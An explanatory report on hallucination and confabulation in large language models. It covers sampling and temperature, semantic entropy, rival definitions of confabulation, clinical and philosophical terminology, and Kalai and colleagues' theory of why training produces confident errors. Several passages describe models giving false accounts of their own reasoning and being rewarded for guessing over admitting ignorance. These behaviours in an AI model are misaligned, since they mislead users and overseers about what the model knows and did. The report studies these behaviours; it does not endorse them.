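# Confabulation in large language models: not knowing the answer and not knowing how to phrase it

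## How a language model produces an answer, and why answers vary

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. They answer a huge range of questions correctly, but they also make false statements in the same fluent prose, with nothing in the wording to warn the reader. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. Some reserve "confabulation" for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question.

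Because of that instability, one possible check without a reference book is to ask the model the same question ten times and see whether the answers agree. But answers can disagree for two different reasons. The model may lack the fact and give different names, or it may have the fact and phrase it in different ways. Following a single answer as the model builds it helps show why both happen.

### Tokens and their probabilities

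Models work on tokens, which the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

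A model answers a question by the same process. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" is in place, to "Darwin". The model doesn't look anything up at any step. Whatever it has learned about Darwin is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted (Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them).

The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. If the answer consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, then

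P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given". In the textbook's example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 given "all", so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The product shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. Even if each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of only about 0.35.

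The number of possible answers grows rapidly with their length. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) put it at about 9.5 × 10⁹³ for a text of twenty tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. Nobody can list that many answers with their probabilities, so researchers have to sample a few to estimate how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

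### Sampling, temperature and the random seed

The simplest way to pick a token is to take the most probable one every time, which is called greedy decoding. The alternative is sampling, in which the software chooses a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "all" comes up in about 44 of 100 draws. One early draw can affect everything after it, because each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next.

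A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first computes a raw score zᵢ for each token i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy case with four candidate tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

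| Candidate | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Token 2 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Token 3 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Token 4 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

All three columns come from the same four scores. At the lowest temperature the first token is drawn nearly nine times in ten, and at the highest it is drawn less than half the time. The variation in a model's answers therefore depends partly on the temperature, which is set independently of what the model has learned, and anyone who wants to read variation as a sign of ignorance has to fix the temperature first. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), higher temperatures gave more diverse but less accurate answers, and an intermediate value of 0.5 worked best for telling right answers from wrong ones.

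The random numbers come from an algorithm that imitates chance. It starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same stream of draws. If the model, the text, the settings and the numerical conditions are also the same, the same seed reproduces the same answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1, changing only the seed. They also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, as an estimate of the model's best attempt, and graded that one for correctness.

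Greedy decoding, which software usually uses when the temperature is set to zero, removes all variation in theory but not quite in practice. Computers round off at each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes how such differences reach the token probabilities and can change which tokens the software selects. Hardware can also affect the result, so the experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 runtime configurations. Users have even less control with commercial services. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines that a server processes requests in batches, and that the result can change with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server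 is. These effects make it harder to reproduce a result exactly, but the experiments on confabulation mostly study the variation that appears when researchers sample on purpose.

### One question, asked several times

Suppose someone samples answers to "What is the capital of France?" and gets "Paris" about half the time, "Rome" somewhat less often and, now and then, "London". Suppose a second model gives "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" somewhat less often and, now and then, "London". Kuhn and colleagues use this pair of invented cases, with the following probabilities:

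| Probability | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| 0.1 | London | London |

The usual measure of such a spread is entropy. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

with ln the natural logarithm. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and it is highest when all outcomes are equally likely (three equally likely answers give ln 3, about 1.10). For the first model the three terms are 0.35, 0.37 and 0.23, which add up to 0.94 after rounding. For the second model the terms are the same, so the entropy is 0.94 again.

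Yet the first model contradicts itself in half its answers, while the second gives the right capital nine times in ten. The formula treats every distinct string as a separate outcome, so "It's Paris" differs from "Paris" as much as "Rome" does. To fix this, Kuhn and colleagues propose semantic entropy, which computes the spread over meanings instead of strings.

The wording of two answers is a poor guide to whether they mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a medical question, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" (a cancer drug). Under identical instructions, a model sometimes names the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, though the two names differ by only one letter. By contrast, "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" make the same claim in a different word order.

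Variation in content is an incomplete guide to whether a model knows the answer, though much of the research on detecting confabulations starts from it. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text lacks the fact but repeats the same wrong answer at every attempt, a case that Farquhar and colleagues set aside. And a model that wavers between Paris and Rome under one phrasing of the question might answer consistently under another, in which case it is odd to say that it lacked the fact. Whether it knew the answer depends on what "know" means for a language model.

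### What it means for a model to know something

Most of the experiments use closed-book question answering, in which the model receives only the question, with no documents or search engine, and has to answer from its parameters. The term appears in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), an early attempt to measure how many facts models of different sizes had stored. All the models tested in *NanoKnow* (2026) became much more accurate when given a passage from their own training data that contained the answer. Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that came with their questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

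Closed-book accuracy alone doesn't show what a model knows. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who differed by profession in which definitions they preferred. The paper also describes the test that much of the technical literature relies on, in which a model fills in a blank, such as "The capital of Germany is __". A model that fills in Berlin passes, but the same model might fill in Hamburg after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __", and a test with one wording would miss this.

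Researchers have tightened the test in different directions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate storing a fact from being able to retrieve it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampled eight answers to each question at temperature 1, and counted a question as passed when more than half of the gradable answers were right. In their terms:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that restore the fact's original surroundings. It gets the source text up to the point just before the answer, and either continues the sentence or answers a question about it.
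- A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four questions about it: two phrasings in the direction of the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but the frontier models in the study failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but does not count as known if the model fails even once.

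Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, instead measure knowledge by degree. They collect many candidate answers to a question, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score may come from the token probabilities or from the numbers inside the network. A model can do well on this measure even if the answer it prints is wrong.

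In this field, "knowledge" means what researchers can show that a model produces or encodes. The term does not imply belief or understanding, and a claim that a model "knows" something is only as reliable as the test supporting it.

### Activations and probes

As the model processes a text, it represents each token position by a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. It computes the scores for the next token from the list at the last position. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a new prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the parameters.

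A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, trained one to predict from the network's final activations whether the model had answered a question correctly. It did well on questions like those in its training set and noticeably worse on other kinds, which is a reason to check what questions any probe was trained on.

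### Two ways to grade a warning signal

A probe's output, the entropy of ten samples and a model's own statement of confidence can all serve as warning signs that an answer is wrong. Researchers usually compare these signals by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a signal gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Five of the six possible pairs are ranked correctly (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

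A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A signal can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still be badly calibrated. If every right answer came with 99% confidence and every wrong one with 98%, the AUROC would be 1, but none of the answers given with 98% confidence would be right.

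Kuhn and colleagues prefer the AUROC for free-text answers because an answer such as "It's Paris" can be worded in many ways. Checking calibration requires the model's total probability for the correct answer across all possible wordings. The model gives a probability for each string but not for the meaning the strings share, and there are far too many strings to add up their probabilities.

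## What researchers mean by hallucination and confabulation

Evaluating a warning signal for hallucinations requires deciding which answers it should flag, and researchers have never agreed on that. Some count every false statement as a hallucination, while others count only those that a model makes without expressing doubt. Several authors adopted "confabulation" as a narrower term, but it now has two technical definitions, and a wrong answer can be a confabulation under one but not the other.

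### From unfaithful text to any false statement

Farquhar and colleagues trace the machine-learning use of "hallucination" to systems that filled in details their input did not support. Some researchers wanted this behaviour, and others reported it as a fault. The word had a fairly definite meaning in research on summarisation and translation, where it meant that a system's output departed from its source text. Many papers repeat the definition "content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

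Early surveys of the field divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which can't be verified from it. If a newspaper article reports that a bridge opened in 1932, a summary that gives the year as 1923 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that gets the year right but adds that the bridge is made of steel, which the article never mentions, contains an extrinsic one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) starts its history of the term with this division.

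An extrinsic hallucination can be true, since the bridge may really be made of steel. One of the summarisation papers that Kim and colleagues list is titled *Hallucinated but Factual!*, which would be a contradiction if "hallucination" meant a falsehood.

Chatbots made the older meaning harder to apply. Someone who types in a trivia question supplies no source text, so the only thing to check the answer against is the world. Later surveys therefore separate two kinds of hallucination:

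- A *factuality* hallucination conflicts with real-world facts. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia produces one.
- A *faithfulness* hallucination conflicts with the material or instructions that the user supplied. A model produces one if it summarises a company report and turns revenue of £4 million into £5 million.

A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false. If the company's accountants made a mistake and the true figure was £5 million, the summary that repeats their figure is false and the unfaithful one is true. Kim and colleagues describe another scheme with three categories, for output that conflicts with the input, the context or the facts. Closed-book question answering has no source text, so the errors that matter are factual.

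In a blog post about their 2024 paper, Farquhar and colleagues complain that "hallucination" has come to cover almost every kind of error, though there is no reason to expect one mechanism behind all of them. A single hallucination rate would combine errors that may need different fixes. More documents may help a model whose training data lacked a fact, but may not help one that misread a figure in a report it was already given.

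### Whether an admission of doubt counts

Researchers also disagree about how convincing an error has to be to count as a hallucination. The loosest view that Kim and colleagues describe requires only that the error be fluent and coherent. They reject this view because current models nearly always write fluently, so the requirement excludes almost nothing. They adopt the strictest view, which requires the error to be confident.

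They count a response as confident if its wording does not explicitly express uncertainty. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is therefore a hallucination, and "I'm not sure, but maybe Sydney" is not, although both name the wrong city. "I don't know" is not a hallucination either, even if a grader marks it as incorrect. They define confidence this way because a false statement without a qualifier gives the reader no cue to check it. The definition does not depend on how uncertain the model is internally. A model may spread its probability over a dozen cities and still name one without a qualifier.

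To see which definitions researchers use in practice, Kim and colleagues collected 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences, covering 2021 to 2025, and sorted them:

| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| A confident or plausible error | 32 | 35% |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 | 21% |
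| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

About a fifth of the papers still use the older, source-based meaning, so hallucination rates across the whole set don't all measure the same thing.

Kim and colleagues also asked whether each paper treats detecting hallucinations as separate from estimating uncertainty, and they report that 23% do. That figure includes papers that acknowledge the difference without acting on it, and it leaves out four papers that draw the distinction but define hallucination as unfaithful or self-contradictory output. Adding those four brings the count in their tables to 25 of 91, or 27%. Selecting papers by searching for "hallucination" in titles also misses work such as Kuhn and colleagues' *Semantic Uncertainty*, and researchers who keep the two ideas apart may be the most likely to put "uncertainty" in the title instead.

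"Uncertainty" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. The model writes expressed uncertainty, such as "I don't know", while a researcher computes estimated uncertainty, such as the entropy of ten sampled answers. A detector built on entropy can be useful even though high entropy does not by itself mean that a statement is false. But if its evaluation counts "I don't know" as an error, the detector's results will look better when it flags responses that already express uncertainty.

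Kim and colleagues then surveyed 24 researchers who were first authors on hallucination papers. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and 4 said their own work did so. They answered before seeing the proposed taxonomy, which removes one source of bias. Still, the sample is small, and the reported result combines expressed and estimated uncertainty, so it doesn't show which distinction the 23 had in mind.

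The same survey asked which dimensions matter most for sorting hallucinations, and respondents could choose several. Nineteen of the 24 respondents chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies knowledge it has, making this the most popular choice. The papers in the audit rarely test for this. Kim and colleagues found that 15% of the 91 papers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge or retraining, and that most of those did not check whether the error went away when someone rephrased the question.

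### The clinical analogy

Some objections to the term "hallucination" come from medicine. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that in psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. A patient with schizophrenia, for example, may hear a voice in a silent room. A language model has no sensory experiences, so it can't hallucinate in this sense. On their account, it is "making things up", which clinicians already call confabulation.

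In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) define confabulations as false memories that fill gaps in a person's recollection. They are common in dementia and in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. A patient asked about yesterday might describe a trip to the market that never happened. The story fits the patient's life, and the patient typically believes it, which is why de Boer and colleagues use the phrase "honest lying".

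ChatGPT can do something similar when a lawyer asks it for precedents, supplying nonexistent cases with realistic names and dates. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that "confabulation" is less familiar to the public and less evocative than "hallucination", but they think it more accurately describes how a model produces plausible detail from learned patterns, without implying consciousness.

Smith and colleagues extend the analogy to the brain's hemispheres. Confabulation often follows damage to the right side of the brain, so they compare a language model to a left hemisphere working alone, and a human reviewer to the right hemisphere that would put its output in context. The comparison is harmless as an argument for human oversight in medicine, but it isn't evidence about how models make errors. The researchers also suggest that the probabilistic nature of a model's output probably explains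 its false statements. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model can still pick a wrong answer under greedy decoding, which removes the random draw.

De Boer and colleagues are more careful to limit the likeness between patients and models to observable behaviour, where both fill gaps and produce a coherent result. A patient has lost or muddled the memory of an event, whereas a model has no memories of events, and its "gaps" are limits of the training data or of what the parameters encode. If a model repeats a falsehood from its training data, they regard it as misinformed rather than confabulating.

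De Boer and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for systems such as Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, which sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, especially when the recording is silent or noisy. Whisper's output can fail to match its input signal, which makes the error comparable to false perception. This use of the term roughly follows the distinction between faithfulness and factuality, since a transcript can be unfaithful to its recording, but a chatbot answering from its parameters has no such source. By the same reasoning, a summariser that adds steel to its description of the bridge would be closer to Whisper than to the patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, although de Boer and colleagues do not discuss that case.

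The clinical word also appears in voluntary guidance on managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists "confabulation" as one of twelve risks and briefly defines it as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". A fuller description adds output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts earlier statements in the same context. One of its examples is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. NIST's "confabulation" is no narrower than "hallucination", since it covers the misread company report, the invented court case and the repeated misconception.

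### Fabrication, bullshit and the charge of anthropomorphism

Some researchers prefer the term "fabrication". Kim and colleagues cite a survey by Narayanan Venkit and others in which about 40% of respondents preferred it. The word doesn't suggest perception or memory, but in ordinary English it usually implies a deliberate act.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) propose replacing the medical vocabulary with "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech made without caring whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, cares about the truth enough to misrepresent it. Hicks and colleagues argue that "bullshit" fits the output of language models better than "lie" or "hallucination", because the models cannot be concerned with truth and their designers built them to produce text that looks like a sincere claim. They think the choice of word matters because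 descriptions of a new technology shape how policymakers and the public understand it.

One difficulty is that Frankfurt's bullshitter seems to have an intention. In a passage that the linguistics blog Language Log quotes in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter necessarily attempts to deceive people about his "enterprise", or what he is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater were aware of the problem. In the *Correction* they published in July 2024, they repeat that they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions at all, and that they will give some ways in which ChatGPT might be understood to have them. Their appeal to indifference doesn't require intentions, since a program can lack concern for truth without intending anything.

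A more serious drawback of "bullshit", for anyone trying to find errors, is that the term does not distinguish a model's correct answers from its mistakes. Frankfurt says that bullshit need not be false. If indifference to truth makes an output bullshit, then "Canberra" qualifies as fully as "Sydney" when a model is asked for the capital of Australia. The word may still be a fair description of how the text is produced.

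All of these words can be criticized as anthropomorphic, meaning that they attribute human characteristics to things that are not human. NIST reports that some commenters objected to both "hallucination" and "fabrication" for this reason, and it also lists inappropriate anthropomorphism as a risk of generative AI. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* (2026) extends the criticism to "confabulation" and "bullshit", arguing that both presume an agent with some attitude to the truth. This seems fair. The standard clinical definition of confabulation mentions false memory and the absence of any intent to deceive, and it is odd to note that absence in a system that may have no intentions.

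Smith and colleagues reply that they mean the word as a metaphor for a function, and that a more exact metaphor does less harm than a loose one. Farquhar and colleagues agree that metaphors need care here, but they take the spread of "hallucination" as a sign that it points to something important, which they try to define more precisely. Their answer is better because anyone can check their definition by running the model and counting how often ten answers disagree, without deciding whether the metaphor is apt or whether machines are conscious.

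"Confabulation" has a second sense, which has little to do with getting facts wrong. Psychologists use it for a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour, and writers on AI apply it to a model's false account of its own reasoning. Suppose the right option is A in every worked example in a prompt, and this pattern leads the model to choose A for a new question. When asked why, the model gives an argument about the subject matter and doesn't mention the pattern. The chosen option may be correct, and the model may choose it every time, so asking again would not expose the false explanation. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to move the right option to a different letter and see whether the model still chooses A.

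### Two technical definitions that conflict

Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and arbitrary. They use "arbitrary" to mean that the answer is sensitive to details that should not matter, such as the random seed. Their blog post describes the test as giving the model the same prompt again with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes.

Because Farquhar and colleagues define confabulations as arbitrary, they exclude learned misconceptions, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. They argue that these errors have different causes and that lumping them together is unhelpful, but they do not claim that the excluded errors are rarer or less harmful than confabulations.

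Kim and colleagues, writing two years later, define the word by what it takes to get the right answer out. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Let c₀ be the original prompt for a question Q, and let V(Q) be a set of other conditions under which someone puts the same question to the model. These conditions combine rewordings that add no hints, different instructions (such as "answer with a short phrase") and different decoding settings. Each question then gets one of four labels for a given model:

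- *No hallucination*, if the model answers c₀ correctly.
- *Semantic illusion*, if it answers c₀ wrongly but at least one condition in V(Q) produces the right answer.
- *Expressed uncertainty*, if no condition produces the right answer and at least one produces a response such as "I don't know".
- *Confabulation*, if every condition produces a wrong answer and none produces an expression of doubt.

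Writing r(v) for the model's response under condition v, the last label is

confabulation(Q) ⇔ for every v in {c₀} ∪ V(Q), r(v) is incorrect and r(v) expresses no uncertainty.

The wrong answers do not have to match. A model that gives a different false date under every wording still meets this definition.

The question about the target of Sotorasib, which Farquhar and colleagues use as an example of confabulation, shows how much the two definitions differ. Suppose a model answers the question ten times, giving the right answer, KRAS G12C, six times and the wrong one, G12D, four times. By Farquhar and colleagues' definition, the four G12D answers are confabulations because they are wrong and only the random seed made them differ from the right ones.

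Kim and colleagues' definition depends on the model's response to the original prompt. If the model answers G12D there but gives the correct answer, G12C, under at least some other conditions, the question counts as a semantic illusion. If its response to the original prompt happens to be G12C, the label is "no hallucination", even though another user sending the same prompt could get G12D.

Kim and colleagues borrow the term "semantic illusion" from psychology. When people hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many answer "two", failing to apply their knowledge that the ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues use the same question and report that models can make the same mistake, but they present it as an example of *confabulation*. The psychological literature evidently allows either term.

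We can locate most of the disagreement by asking whether the model's answers vary and whether it ever gives the right one. In the table, we assume that the model never expresses doubt.

| | The right answer sometimes appears | The right answer never appears |
|---|---|---|
| **The answers vary** | Farquhar and colleagues: the wrong ones are confabulations. Kim and colleagues: semantic illusion, if the original prompt got a wrong answer. | Both: confabulation. |
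| **The answers do not vary** | The model is always right, so there is no error. | Farquhar and colleagues: not a confabulation. Kim and colleagues: confabulation. |

Sotorasib belongs at the top left. For the top right, Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the function of a protein, STARD10, which transports lipids. A version of Llama 2 gave a different account of its function in each answer they print, among them regulating the cell's skeleton and inhibiting an enzyme involved in cell division. If no rewording produces the right function either, both definitions apply. (Farquhar and colleagues did not try rewordings, because their test does not call for them.)

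At the bottom right is the learned misconception, such as a model that always answers "10 per cent" when asked how much of the brain people use, however the question is worded. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude this case. Kim and colleagues' definition includes it, but it fits poorly with their clinical analogy. They argue that "confabulation" suits persistent errors because the clinical term refers to missing or inaccessible memory. But this model has learned something false rather than lacking a memory, and de Boer and colleagues do not use the word for that case. Clinical usage also does not line up neatly with persistence, since de Boer and colleagues describe patients who retrieve real memories in the wrong order.

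One kind of error doesn't fit in the table because the definitions differ in what they vary. Farquhar and colleagues vary the seed and keep the wording fixed, while Kim and colleagues also vary the wording. The model in the earlier example names Berlin as the capital of Germany under one wording and Hamburg under another. If it gives Hamburg on every draw for the second wording, the answer doesn't change with the seed, so Farquhar and colleagues would not call the error a confabulation. Someone who starts from the second wording and then tries the first would find a semantic illusion.

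The definitions differ partly because they serve different purposes. Farquhar and colleagues want to catch errors by sampling several answers to the same question, so they define confabulation to cover the errors this method can reveal. Kim and colleagues want to know which remedy to try. If some rewording of the question gets the right answer, changing the prompt may be enough. If none does, the model probably needs new information.

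Neither label directly shows what a model knows. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a question's label depends on the conditions they tested. Adding a condition can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because any earlier correct answer still counts. Their count of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on the number of questions whose answers the model cannot reach. They do not stress the opposite risk in the definition. When only two answers are plausible, as with G12C and G12D, a model that is purely guessing will be right about half the time, and one lucky guess is enough for the question to be labeled a "semantic illusion".

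Varying answers do not prove ignorance either, though some authors write as if they did. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes confabulation as answering without sufficient knowledge, which then leads to arbitrary or contradictory answers. Farquhar and colleagues defined confabulation by its symptom, and this description adds a cause. An experimenter who asks the Sotorasib question ten times and gets different answers still needs separate evidence that the model lacks the fact.

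### Terms from here on

Because the two definitions of "confabulation" differ, the rest of this report uses Farquhar and colleagues' definition unless another author is named. It also uses plainer names for Kim and colleagues' two categories.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Fluent output that is false or unsupported and carries no sign of uncertainty; the umbrella term |
| Confabulation | A wrong and arbitrary answer, which changes with irrelevant details such as the seed |
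| Consistent error | The same wrong answer every time someone samples the same question |
| Persistent error | An error that no tested rewording, instruction or decoding setting corrects, though the wrong answers may differ (Kim and colleagues' "confabulation") |
| Recoverable error | An error that at least one tested rewording, instruction or decoding setting corrects (Kim and colleagues' "semantic illusion") |
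| Expressed uncertainty | A response stating that the model does not know or is unsure |
| Abstention | Declining to answer |

"Confabulation" and "consistent error" describe how a model answers when someone repeats a question in the same wording, while "persistent" and "recoverable" describe how it answers when someone rewords the question. A single error can therefore take a term from each pair. The G12D answer is a recoverable confabulation, the Hamburg error is consistent but recoverable, and the brain myth is consistent and persistent.

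## Why training produces confident wrong answers

The terms above describe how wrong answers behave when someone asks again, but they don't explain why a model gives a wrong answer when it could say that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn.

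Developers train large language models in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a huge corpus, which produces a base model. During post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and avoid falsehoods, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if the corpus contains none, and they argue that post-training leaves many errors in place because the usual tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. The proof is sound, given its assumptions. The argument about tests is plausible but has much less evidence behind it.

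### From writing statements to judging them

The claim has to be about models that do reasonably well at the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the language as a whole, including text outside the corpus. A model could avoid all errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by copying out random passages from an error-free corpus, but it would do badly at that goal.

Kalai and colleagues compare generation with a task that looks easier, which they call Is-It-Valid. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, then toss a coin to decide where to draw a statement from. On heads, they draw it from the training distribution, which they assume contains only valid statements. On tails, they draw it from E, with every error equally likely. A classifier then has to label the statement valid or invalid.

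Any language model can do this job, because it gives every statement x a probability p̂(x). The rule is to call x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then connects the two tasks:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the base model generates an error, and err_iiv is the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label. The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that the rule accepts as valid and the share of training text that the rule accepts.

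To prove this, suppose the rule wrongly accepts a fraction a of all the errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a fraction a of the model's output. Suppose the rule also wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a fraction b of the training text. If δ is zero, rejected statements make up the same fraction b of the model's output. Valid statements account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The error rate is therefore at least a + b − |V|/|E|, and imperfect calibration can lower this bound by at most δ. The coin toss gives each kind of mistake half the weight, so err_iiv is (a + b)/2, which gives the formula.

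The bound can be tight, as in the case of a single birthday. Ignoring leap years, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that has learned nothing about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the right date, which makes err_iiv 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

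If the model instead gives the right date a probability of 99%, the rule makes no mistakes and the bound drops below zero, where it has no effect. The bound implies that anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise also produces errors in generated text. This is useful because statisticians have studied the causes of misclassification for decades.

### Why pretraining keeps a model calibrated

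The theorem is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect pretraining to make it small because pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text.

Suppose the statements in A make up 70% of a model's output but only 60% of the training text. Multiplying the probabilities of these statements by a factor s slightly below 1, and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the loss. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the 10-point gap. A model whose loss is at a minimum must therefore have no gap, if the network is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

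This is a weak requirement. It concerns one threshold, and a model can satisfy it by giving every statement the same probability. There is some empirical support too. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated and that the version after reinforcement learning was less so. (That test concerns the probabilities of the letters A to D, which is not the same as calibration over facts that a model generates.)

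Calibration also keeps a base model from avoiding errors by always answering "I don't know." Suppose that questions about someone's birthday in the training text are followed by a date 90% of the time and by "I don't know" 10% of the time. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it gives that answer ten times as often as the text does. Its δ is 0.9, so the bound no longer guarantees any errors. A base model can avoid these errors only by being miscalibrated, and the pretraining loss pushes it toward calibration.

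### Facts that appear only once

No rule leads from a person's name to their birthday, so if the date wasn't in its training data, a model can only guess. Einstein's birthday appears so often that large models seldom get it wrong, but a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary.

To estimate how much a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate. Take N training examples, each consisting of a prompt and a response, and count the prompts that appear exactly once with an actual answer. If S is that number, the singleton rate is

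sr = S / N.

The idea comes from Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If we take out one example, the person it describes is missing from the rest exactly when that person is a singleton, appearing only once. The share of examples about singletons therefore estimates how often the next example will be about someone new.

For arbitrary facts, with at least 99% probability over the random facts and training examples, any training method then gives

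err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers available for prompt c, which is 364 for a birthday. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is the limit for very large N. With δ at zero and a singleton rate of 20%, the formula gives a floor of 7.7% for a million training examples and 18.0% for a hundred million.

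The errors in the theorem come from people who never appeared in the training data. The singletons, people whose birthdays were mentioned once, only serve to estimate how common unseen people are, and a model may get all of the singletons' birthdays right. A model that memorised everything it saw and guessed evenly among the dates for everybody else would come close to the floor. The paper also proves that some calibrated model does about this well (its error rate is at most 20.1% in the case with a hundred million examples), so nobody can prove a much higher floor from these assumptions.

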